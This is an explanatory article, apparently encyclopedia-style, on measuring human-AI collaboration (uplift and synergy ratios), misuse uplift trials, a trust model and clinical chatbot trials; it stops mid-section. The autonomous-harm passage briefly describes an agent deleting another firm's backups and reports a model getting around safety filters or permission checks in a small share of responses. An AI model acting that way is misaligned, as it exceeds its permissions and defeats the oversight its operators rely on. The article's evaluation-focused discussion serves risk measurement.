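# When a human in the loop lowers AI performance, and what that means for measuring misuse risk

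## Human alone, AI alone and the two together

Research on human–AI collaboration studies how well people and artificial intelligence (AI) perform tasks together. Its experiments compare up to three conditions: the human alone, with ordinary tools such as a search engine; the AI alone; and the team, which is a person using the AI. Suppose a person scores 40 out of 100 on a test, an AI scores 80 and the team scores 65. The team's score is a gain of 25 points compared with the person alone, but a loss of 15 points compared with the AI alone.

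Two ratios express this. Uplift, which some researchers call augmentation, compares the team with the human alone:

U = team score / human-alone score = 65 / 40 = 1.63

Synergy compares the team with whichever of its members does better alone:

S = team score / max(human alone, AI alone) = 65 / 80 = 0.81

A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the person gains 63% from working with the AI, and the team falls 19% short of the AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI needs U. If it is deciding whether a doctor should revise every answer the AI gives, it needs S. U is above 1 and S is below 1 only when the team performs better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

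Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed U as the main measure of how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. They favor the ratio partly because it has no units, which lets researchers compare results from very different tests. Comparisons are still safest within a single test, because the highest possible U depends on the person's score without AI. Someone who scores 80 out of 100 alone cannot show a U above 1.25, however good the AI, while someone who scores 10 could reach a U of 10. The ratio also changes if graders count errors instead of points. In the example, the person's errors fall from 60 to 35, an improvement by a factor of 1.71.

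Teams often score between the human alone and the AI alone, as in the example. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On average, teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). They fell short of the better of the two members by 0.35 standard deviations, much as they had in the 106 earlier experiments reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). But the shortfall rests on far less evidence than the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, under 9%, included a score for the AI alone, and the experiments behind them may differ from the rest in other ways too. Results also varied widely between studies, so neither average is a good guide to any particular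 task.

### Human-uplift trials

The missing AI-alone score matters a good deal in safety testing. A human-uplift trial is an experiment, usually randomized, that compares people who have access to an AI with people who do not. The organisers set every group the same task and grade all the work on the same scale. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the AI, provided that the difference is too large to be luck. In trials about misuse, the task is a safe stand-in for part of a harmful project, such as a written plan or an attack on a practice computer network. Some participants are novices with no training in the field, and others are experts with professional training in it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which the organisers randomly split novices into one group with standard internet resources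 and another that had AI models as well.

The word "uplift" implies a gain, but a trial can find no gain or even a loss, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues tabulated, four gave no figure for U. The values from the other five ranged from 0.94 to 2.5, and several were too uncertain to distinguish from 1. The word is also used loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, which has nothing to do with human performance.

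Developers run these trials because their safety policies describe danger partly in terms of how a model could help a person do harm. One threshold in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic weighs uplift trials alongside automated tests and the judgement of outside experts when it decides whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Automated tests alone cannot settle this, because a model may contain knowledge that a novice never asks for, misunderstands or cannot put into practice.

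Governments have similar reasons. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 157 participants attempted computer-security challenges, half of them with AI and half without. The institute wanted to know how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than professionals, and a trial with people is a sensible way to find out. Under a European Union code of practice, companies that make general-purpose AI models are asked to evaluate each serious risk with state-of-the-art methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies as an example of such methods in its account of the code.

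Participants in the control group work without AI but usually have internet access, because a real attacker would have it too. Without a search engine, the human-alone score in the example might drop from 40 to 20. U would then double to 3.25, wrongly attributing to the AI help that the web already offers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, describes basic internet access without AI as the common arrangement, but warns that it is getting harder to maintain. Search engines now have AI built in, and a participant who wants to cheat can open a chatbot at home. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, in which the control group would probably have no way to get the drug. Such leaks lower U. If stray AI help raised the control group's score from 40 to 50, U would fall from 1.63 to 1.30, even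 though the model would be just as useful.

Organisers can block websites or hand out restricted laptops. They can also use a baseline from a fixed date. In April 2026, Anthropic said it measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A fixed baseline keeps U from shrinking just because everyone's ordinary tools have improved, but it makes U a poorer guide to what a new model adds to the tools people already have.

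Whatever the control group may use, the standard form of the trial has two arms, or groups: people with AI and people without. Of the 16 studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues, 15 were randomized trials with at least those two arms. The standard form has no AI-alone arm, and the reason lies partly in the method, which randomizes people. An AI working alone is not a participant whom anyone can assign to a group. Testers have to run it separately on the same task and give its work to the same graders. If they skip that step, a trial that finds 40 for the control group and 65 for the team is compatible with any of these cases:

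| AI-alone score | U | S |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 1.63 | 1.30 |
| 80 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 95 | 1.63 | 0.68 |

If the AI alone scores 30 or 50, the person and the AI achieve something together that neither can do separately. If it scores 80 or 95, the person is holding the AI back. If it scores 65, participants may simply have handed in the AI's work. That possibility is one reason Vaccaro, Song and colleagues want every uplift study to include all three conditions.

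The score for the AI alone also needs care because it depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, time and the software built around it. A tester who asks only one question may record 50 for a model that could reach 80 with a search tool and several hours of work, which would make S look better than it should.

Some trials have more than two arms. Anthropic's April 2026 results include a biology exercise with an internet-only control group, groups of biologists who used AI, and an arm in which the model Claude Mythos Preview worked as an agent, planning and carrying out many steps by itself. Graders counted critical failures in written work, so lower is better. The twelve people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and five runs of the agent averaged 4.0. With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck.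 Still, there is no sign that the biologists improved on what the model produced without them, and a two-arm trial could not have tested this.

### Assisted misuse, agentic misuse and autonomous harm

How much the missing arm matters depends on who does the harmful work. In assisted misuse, a person carries out a harmful project and uses AI for advice or for parts of the work. A swindler might ask a chatbot to polish fraudulent letters, then choose the victims, send the letters and collect the money without further help. The relevant comparison here is between the team and the human alone, so the right ratio is U, which an uplift trial measures.

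In agentic misuse, a person sets a harmful goal and an AI agent carries out most of the task. A thief might tell an agent to steal a company's customer records, then leave it to work. The AI-alone condition is the closest match here, because the person contributes little beyond the goal. If the invented scores measured success at such a theft, a two-arm trial would show that AI makes the thief 1.63 times as effective. A thief who let the agent work alone would be 80 / 40 = 2 times as effective. Real cases can fall anywhere between the swindler and this thief, since a person may check on an agent every hour, correct its mistakes or supply a password it lacks.

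Autonomous harm is harm that an AI agent causes without a human user asking for it. A company might tell an agent to free up storage space, for example, and the agent might delete another firm's backups to do it. A high score on a harmful task in the AI-alone condition shows that an agent could do the damage, but testers also need to know how often it would do so unprompted. Anthropic therefore treats misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, as a separate threat with its own evidence. That evidence includes how often unwanted behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The company found Claude Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

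U has no meaning for autonomous harm. Nobody is trying to cause the damage, so there is no human user to uplift, and no team score or human-alone score to divide it by.

A different problem arises when there is a user who scores zero without AI, because U divides by the human-alone score. If the team score stays at 65 while the human-alone score falls from 1 to 0.1, U rises from 65 to 650, and it grows without limit as the human-alone score approaches zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues therefore write U as infinite in this case and read it as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the AI has enabled someone to do a task they could not do at all without it. They think the model then deserves the closest scrutiny.

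An infinite U is reasonable as an alarm, but it does not measure the size of the effect, since team scores of 5 and 90 both produce it. In a small trial, one person's result can also determine whether U is infinite. If six of 20 participants succeed with AI and none of 20 succeed without it, U is infinite, but one success in the control group would have made it 6. A zero in the control group also does not prove that unaided people cannot do the task. If 14% of them could, a group of 20 would still have no successes about one time in twenty. The raw scores therefore belong next to the ratio. When both groups score zero, U is undefined, and the trial shows only that the task was too hard for both. Aguirre and colleagues came close to this result on their harder challenges, which almost nobody completed with or without AI. S is steadier because it only requires either the person or the AI to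 score above zero alone. With an AI-alone score of 80 and a team score of 65, S is 0.81 even if the person alone scores zero.

The 15-point gap between the team and the AI in the invented test raises two questions. When does a person with an AI do worse than the AI alone? And if that happens often, do trials that measure only assisted people miss the risk from AI agents working alone?

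## Why a person can make a better machine less accurate

Adding a person to an AI tends to help when the person is better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI is better. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in their 2024 review of 106 experiments, which were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and scored people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from more than 5,000 search results, and provided 370 comparisons. Some participants were doctors, but many were students or paid online workers.

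Scores on such different tasks have no common unit, so the reviewers converted each comparison to an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = (average team score − average baseline score) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula adds a correction for small samples. Compared with their better member, teams had an average effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). That shortfall is small by the usual conventions but unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with the human alone, teams gained an average of 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.74). That gain may be somewhat inflated, because the reviewers saw signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people. They saw no such signs for synergy.

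### Who is better alone

For example, in one experiment from the review, Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave online participants an AI that was right 73% of the time and had them use it on several tasks through the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and teams 69%, so the teams did worse than the AI alone (U = 1.25, S = 0.95). In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and teams 90%, so the teams did better than either people or the AI alone (U and S are both 1.11).

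Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who knows birds can often tell that the AI has a bird wrong. A person who does barely better than a coin toss on fake reviews has no good way to choose which of the AI's verdicts to reject, and will throw out many correct ones. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the averages for the whole review:

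| Type of result | Number of results | Average g for synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Deciding between options | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The gain of 0.46 shows that people who know the task well can do better than split the difference with the AI, which would always leave the team's performance between the two. More than 95% of the systems in the review gave the human the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about arrangements in which the AI makes it.

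The difference between deciding and creating is less certain. The data do show that teams did better on creative tasks than on decisions, relative to the better of their two members. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's announcement of the review, reported that teams on creative tasks often beat the better member, but the average gain rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. One possible reason for the difference is that a person and an AI can divide up the work of writing a text or making an image, whereas in most of the decision experiments both made the whole decision and the person then chose. This matters for misuse because writing a plan or attacking a practice network is open-ended work, while most of the evidence for losses comes from choices between fixed options.

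Dividing the work in advance might help, but only three experiments tried it. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the combination 93%. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote unaided.

Another limit of the review is that most of its experiments predate current language models, and many used simple statistical classifiers. The average loss was 0.59 for those simple models, but only 0.02 for deep learning, the family of methods behind modern AI. Synergy also rose from −0.56 in studies from 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023. But the later review by Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss of 0.35 for generative AI, which suggests that the loss has not disappeared.

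A reviewer raised a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper. People supervise AI in areas such as radiology because they fear rare, disastrous errors, and an average score may not reflect the benefit of catching those. The reviewers agreed that a person may be worth including for this reason even if average accuracy falls, and suggested scores that weight each kind of error by how serious it is.

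### A model of overlap and trust

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out that averages can show when teams fall short but not why. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation using a mathematical model. In the model, a person chooses between two answers that are equally likely at the start by combining their own evidence with the AI's.

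Evidence in the model consists of cues, such as a relevant law of physics or an odd phrase in a hotel review. Each cue points towards the right answer on average, but with random noise. Adding up the cues gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of one answer. If the AI is 88% sure that a review is fake, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of fake, and the log-odds are about 2. If the person is 73% sure that the review is genuine, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 against fake, and the log-odds are about −1.

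When the two have no cues in common, the best thing to do is add these numbers. The sum is +1, so the person should accept that the review is probably fake, with a confidence of 73%. Kong and colleagues let the person multiply the AI's number by a trust factor, β, before adding:

combined evidence = person's log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

At β = 1 the person gives the AI's evidence the weight its accuracy warrants. A β below 1 is under-reliance, and a β above 1 is over-reliance. At β = 0.285 the sum in the example is −1 + 0.57 = −0.43, so the person now calls the review genuine, overruling the AI even though the AI's evidence is much stronger.

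The strength of each side's evidence, written τ, determines how often it is right alone:

accuracy = Φ(√(τ / 2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. The last ingredient is overlap, λ, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If both rely on the same textbook argument, hearing it from the AI adds little, and a rational person would count it only once. With equally strong evidence and an overlap of one half, for example, the right weight on each side is two thirds. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared part twice, an error that economists call correlation neglect. For someone who does this, the team's accuracy is:

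team accuracy = Φ((τ_H + β τ_A) / √(2 (τ_H + β² τ_A + 2 β λ τ_A)))

τ_H is the strength of the human's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The term with λ is the penalty for double counting, and it disappears when there is no overlap.

A perfectly rational user of this AI would never have lower expected accuracy than the AI alone, because they could always give their own evidence zero weight and copy the AI's answer. They would do strictly better unless the AI's evidence already included everything they knew. So if a team does worse than its AI in this model, the cause must be how the person weighs the evidence.

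### A worked example

Take a person who is right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 90% of the time, and no overlap. The first step is to turn the accuracies into strengths:

0.70 = Φ(0.5244), so τ_H = 2 × 0.5244² = 0.55

0.90 = Φ(1.2816), so τ_A = 2 × 1.2816² = 3.28

With ideal weighting, β = 1:

(0.55 + 3.28) / √(2 × (0.55 + 3.28)) = 3.83 / 2.77 = 1.38, and Φ(1.38) ≈ 0.92

The person knows some things that the AI does not, so the team reaches 92%. With β = 0.285, the level of trust that Kong and colleagues estimated from real users:

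numerator: 0.55 + 0.285 × 3.28 = 1.485

denominator: √(2 × (0.55 + 0.285² × 3.28)) = 1.278

1.485 / 1.278 = 1.16, and Φ(1.16) ≈ 0.88

The team is right 88% of the time, well above the person's 70% but below the AI's 90%. U is 1.25 and S is 0.97. An uplift trial would show a solid gain even though the person made the AI's answers slightly worse.

Varying the trust while keeping everything else fixed gives:

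| Trust (β) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the AI) | 70% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.285 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 (ideal) | 92% |
| 2 | 91% |

The team becomes more accurate than the AI once trust reaches about 0.42, so people can improve on the AI even when their trust in it is far from ideal. Over-reliance does little harm here, because even someone who trusts the AI without limit matches its 90% accuracy. It is more dangerous with a poor AI. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, unlimited trust would lower the accuracy of a person who is right 70% of the time to 60%.

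### Complementarity, impairment and automation

Kong and colleagues divide the possible pairings of a person and an AI into three regions. The team is most accurate in the complementarity region, the person alone in the impairment region, and the AI alone in the automation region. Their formulas for the boundaries assume that the person ignores overlap entirely.

Impairment occurs when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person already knows. The overlap between their cues must exceed 1 − β/2, which is one half for someone who fully trusts the AI. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time and shares 90% of its cues with a person who is right 70% of the time. The person treats the repetition as confirmation, and the team's accuracy drops to about 69%. The loss is small, but because of it even U can fall below 1.

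A strong enough AI puts the pairing in the automation region. With no overlap and trust below one half, the AI overtakes the team when its strength exceeds τ_H / (1 − 2β). For the person in the worked example, that threshold is 0.55 / 0.43 = 1.28, or an accuracy of 79%. So if people's habits stay the same while AI improves, a team that once beat its AI will eventually fall behind it. Overlap lowers this threshold. If a person has full trust and ignores an overlap of one half, the team falls behind once the AI is right about 75% of the time.

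Low trust therefore protects people from a weak AI that repeats their own errors, but it also leads them to reject more correct answers from a strong one. A warning to be sceptical of chatbots could help users of a weak model but hold back users of a strong one.

The model assumes that the AI passes on the full strength of its evidence and that the person knows how capable the AI is. Real chatbots can sound equally sure of right and wrong answers. When they do, even a careful user would not know how much weight to give an answer. The model also assumes that the AI already has the whole problem, while a real chatbot has only what its user types.

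### ChatBench

The trust estimate of 0.285 is based on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which tested how well an AI's score on a standard exam predicts what its users will achieve. The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research. Everyone answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Each correct answer earned a bonus of ten cents. Some participants had to answer before they consulted the chatbot, so the researchers could see whether it changed their minds.

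Kong and colleagues describe a sample of 643 workers. For their main estimates they used 315 who had answered first, restricted to cases in which the AI recommended a definite option. Accuracy rose from 61% without AI to 82% with it, a gain of 21 percentage points (U = 1.35). The two chatbots differed in how they compared with their teams:

| Chatbot | AI alone | Team | S | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
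| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.96 | Automation |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 1.01 | Border of complementarity and automation |

The shortfall with GPT-4o is probably too large to be due to chance, but the small advantage with Llama could be. Participants behaved much the same way with both models, so Kong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4o's greater ability. Overlap was only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, which left little opportunity for double counting.

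Even with a trust of 0.285, people followed GPT-4o about 70% of the time when it disagreed with their first answer, because its evidence was often so much stronger than theirs that a quarter of its proper weight was enough to change their minds. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, which recovered most of the gap. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants, who, unlike the rule, could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes notice that it was faulty.

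Distrust is probably only part of the explanation. Chang and colleagues read the conversations and found that users often introduced ambiguity, whereas the AI-alone tests supplied the full question and every answer option. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by its accuracy in those AI-alone tests, so some of what looks like distrust in their estimate may be a reasonable response to worse answers, which the chatbot gave because users asked worse questions. If so, better-calibrated trust would fix only part of the problem.

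*ChatBench* also shows how much elicitation can change the AI-alone score. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many public leaderboards do, the models' scores differed from the teams' scores by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could write freely, as a chatbot normally would. On one leaderboard that uses the single-letter method, GPT-4o scored 48% on high-school mathematics, a subject it handled well when it could write out its reasoning.

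Both chatbots are now far behind the best models. If the AI in the worked example were right 99% of the time and people's trust stayed at 0.285, the team would be right about 98.4% of the time. The ratio of the two scores would be close to 1, but the team would make about 60% more errors than the AI.

### When people overrule a better AI

Newer experiments show both outcomes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict and confidence level from a simulated lie detector. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a judge rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random true account. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the more accurate detector, people scored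 0.76, while the detector's verdicts alone scored 0.90.

Participants mainly resisted the detector's accusations of lying. On a 100-point scale from lie to truth, they moved the accurate detector's verdicts of lying 17 points towards truth on average, but moved its verdicts of truth only about 3 points towards lying. They also moved further from an accusation when the detector was more confident in it. The scale could explain part of this, because a verdict near the end leaves more room to move away from it. But their adjustments to verdicts of truth did not grow with the detector's confidence, so the scale is unlikely to be the full explanation. Loconte and colleagues point to people's habit of assuming honesty, the social cost of calling someone a liar, and overconfidence. Participants who thought they were better than the detector departed from it more.

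This is a clear case of under-reliance, and it depends on what the AI recommends as well as how accurate it is. But the experiment had no human-alone group, so we cannot calculate U from it. The researchers also told participants how accurate the detector was, which users of a real chatbot rarely know.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) reports the opposite result from a trivia tournament. Teams of experienced players chose two AI partners from a pool of 16. On the questions that tested collaboration, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final one. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%. The teams also beat the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the right AI for each question, which no real user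 could do.

Gor and colleagues found that reliance errors were rare. The rate of under-reliance, where players were wrong and failed to adopt a correct AI answer, was 3.9%. The rate of over-reliance, where they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, was 1.7%. But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer. The agreement looked like independent confirmation. Stated confidence helped little when the AIs and players disagreed, and decisions based on it were right only 52.3% of the time.

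Several features of the tournament favoured the teams. The players were experts, and they had two AIs to compare. The question writers had targeted the weaknesses of both humans and AI, so each often had information the other lacked. In terms of Kong and colleagues' model, overlap was probably low and the humans contributed strong evidence of their own. A novice working on an unfamiliar problem would contribute much less evidence.

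A person can also add something when the AI's answers are easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Half of them used an AI that cited the exact passages behind each recommendation. Averaged over the requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the AI alone 93% and students with the AI 94%. Students with the AI scored higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance. They accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, since checking a quotation takes less time than searching a 55-page file.

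### Learning when to trust

The trivia players improved during the tournament. When their two AIs disagreed and one was right, they picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% of the time by the end. They started with no information about the AIs but saw which ones answered correctly in each round, feedback that most experiments don't provide.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the 2024 review too pessimistic. They checked whether participants in its 74 studies were told the correct answer after each attempt. Only ten studies had any condition with such feedback. The typical experiment lasted a single session, with about 30 attempts and no practice.

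Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger in studies whose AI explained its answers, where average synergy was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps people need to see outcomes before they can tell good explanations from merely persuasive ones. That would also explain why the 2024 review found that explanations made no difference on average.

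The evidence is still limited. The +0.30 figure rests on 24 results, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more capable participants. Berger and colleagues call their findings tentative for these reasons and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

They did find more direct signs of learning in three studies that had published every attempt. Participants gradually moved towards the AI's answers when the AI was better than they were and they had useful signals to learn from. If that holds more widely, someone who uses the same AI for months could get closer to its standalone score than a participant who uses it for one afternoon. In the worked example, learning to trust the AI fully would raise the team's accuracy from 88% to 92%. That is only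 two points above the AI alone, because a person who is right 70% of the time can add little to an AI that is right 90% of the time.

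## Medicine: doctors and patients using chatbots

Medicine has some of the best evidence on people who work with a chatbot, because several trials scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. Of the four trials described here, three tested doctors and one tested members of the public, who are more like the novices in an uplift trial. All four used vignettes (written descriptions of a patient's case). The AI models date from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the gaps between the scores matter more than the scores themselves.

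### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 with 50 US physicians, about half of them still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate. The control group had only the usual references. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers in training.

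For each case, participants filled in a worksheet with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Two doctors graded every worksheet without knowing who or what had produced it. They gave credit for sound reasoning as well as the right final answer.

The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. After adjustment for differences between cases and participants, the gain was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored 16 points higher than the control group after adjustment (2 to 30). The size of that difference is very uncertain because GPT-4 alone produced only 18 answers, three for each of the six cases.

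The AI-alone runs also involved considerable human skill. The researchers wrote the prompt, refined it over several attempts using established prompting advice, and pasted in the full text of each case. The participants had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used such a chatbot at most once. So the doctors may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they rejected good advice, or because they asked worse questions than the researchers did. Goh and colleagues raise the second possibility. It fits the finding that physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained about 5 points from GPT-4 while the others gained nothing, but a difference of this size could be due to chance in such a small trial.

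Prompting also matters for uplift trials, because a participant's clumsy prompt lowers the team's score. Outside the trial, people can easily share a good prompt.

### Deciding how to treat a patient

In another trial, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) tested management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient. These decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a 2 cm lump in a lung, for example, a doctor might order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans for someone with a short life expectancy.

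Half of 92 physicians, chosen at random, got access to GPT-4 and basic instruction in how to use it. Each physician had an hour for up to five cases. They received the information in stages, as they would in a hospital, and could not change earlier answers. For each case, a panel of five experts wrote a scoring guide that gave points for every answer they thought reasonable. Hardly anyone would think of all those answers, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

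Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone, again with a prompt from the researchers, scored 43.7% over 25 runs. After adjustment, it was 0.9 points ahead of the assisted physicians, but the interval runs from −7.2 to 9.0, so the physicians may have improved GPT-4's answers, made them worse or done neither.

The two trials used the same model and recruited from the same three institutions at about the same time, yet only one found a large gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it. One plausible reason is that GPT-4 outscored unaided physicians by 18 points on diagnosis but only 8 points on management, so doctors had less room to lower its score on management. That would fit the 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human.

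Graders gave points for good ideas and took none away for bad ones, and longer answers tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain from GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. A chatbot produces long answers easily, so this scoring may also inflate the AI's score when it works alone. One of the researchers rated how much harm each answer could do and found little difference between physicians with and without GPT-4.

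### Two separate opinions, then a comparison

If the doctors in the diagnosis trial fell short because they used GPT-4 badly, a better way of using it should close the gap. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 clinicians and the same six vignettes and scoring scheme. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to lead each clinician through a fixed workflow, without retraining the model.

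The clinician and the AI first analysed the case separately. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticized each diagnosis on the list, and invited the clinician to discuss it. The clinician gave the final answer. In one group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before they wrote their own. In the other, 43 clinicians first wrote their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted them into the system along with the case.

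Those first answers, written without AI, supplied the human-alone score, which averaged 75%. Clinicians who used the AI as a second opinion averaged 82%, and those who saw its opinion first averaged 85%. Both gains were too large to be luck. For the AI-alone score, the researchers graded 30 of the analyses that the system had produced before it received a clinician's opinion. These averaged 87%. (The paper's abstract gives 90%, which is a rounded median.)

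Unaided doctors scored almost the same in both trials, and so did GPT-4 alone, with a median of 92% in the earlier trial and 89.5% in the later one. Only the assisted doctors' scores changed much, rising from 76% to 82% or 85%. Neither a stronger model nor stronger doctors can explain that rise, so most of the earlier gap between assisted doctors and GPT-4 alone probably came from how the doctors used the chatbot.

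It is harder to tell which part of the new procedure helped. The trial had no group with a plain chatbot, so the comparison is between different doctors a year apart. Everett and colleagues report that 32% of participants in the earlier trial were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs. A member of the team also showed everyone how to paste in the complete case, which by itself prevents questions that leave out part of it. Finally, the clinicians in the second-opinion group were revising their own work, and a second look might have raised some of their scores even without AI.

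The difference between the AI alone and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it does not show that they are equal. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two workflows, and the AI-alone score rests on 30 answers, so they could easily have missed a real gap of 2 or 5 points. To show that doctors match the AI, researchers would have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, then run a trial large enough to rule out anything bigger. There was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI.

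The order of the two opinions may also matter. Doctors scored 3 points higher overall when they saw the AI's opinion first, though this could be luck. The gain was 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly. One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears, which helps when that opinion comes from a good AI.

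The AI seemed to anchor on the doctors too. Its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view. But its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the clinician's answers were already in the conversation, compared with 3% when they were not. If doctors give their opinion first, the AI may therefore repeat it and appear to agree. In the previous section's trust model, this means more overlap, so the AI has less to add.

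The second opinion still improved the clinician's diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

### Members of the public

People without medical training did much worse with chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios to imagine facing at home. The causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose the care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice.

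Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others drew up lists of relevant conditions. An answer was correct if it included at least one condition on the list. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

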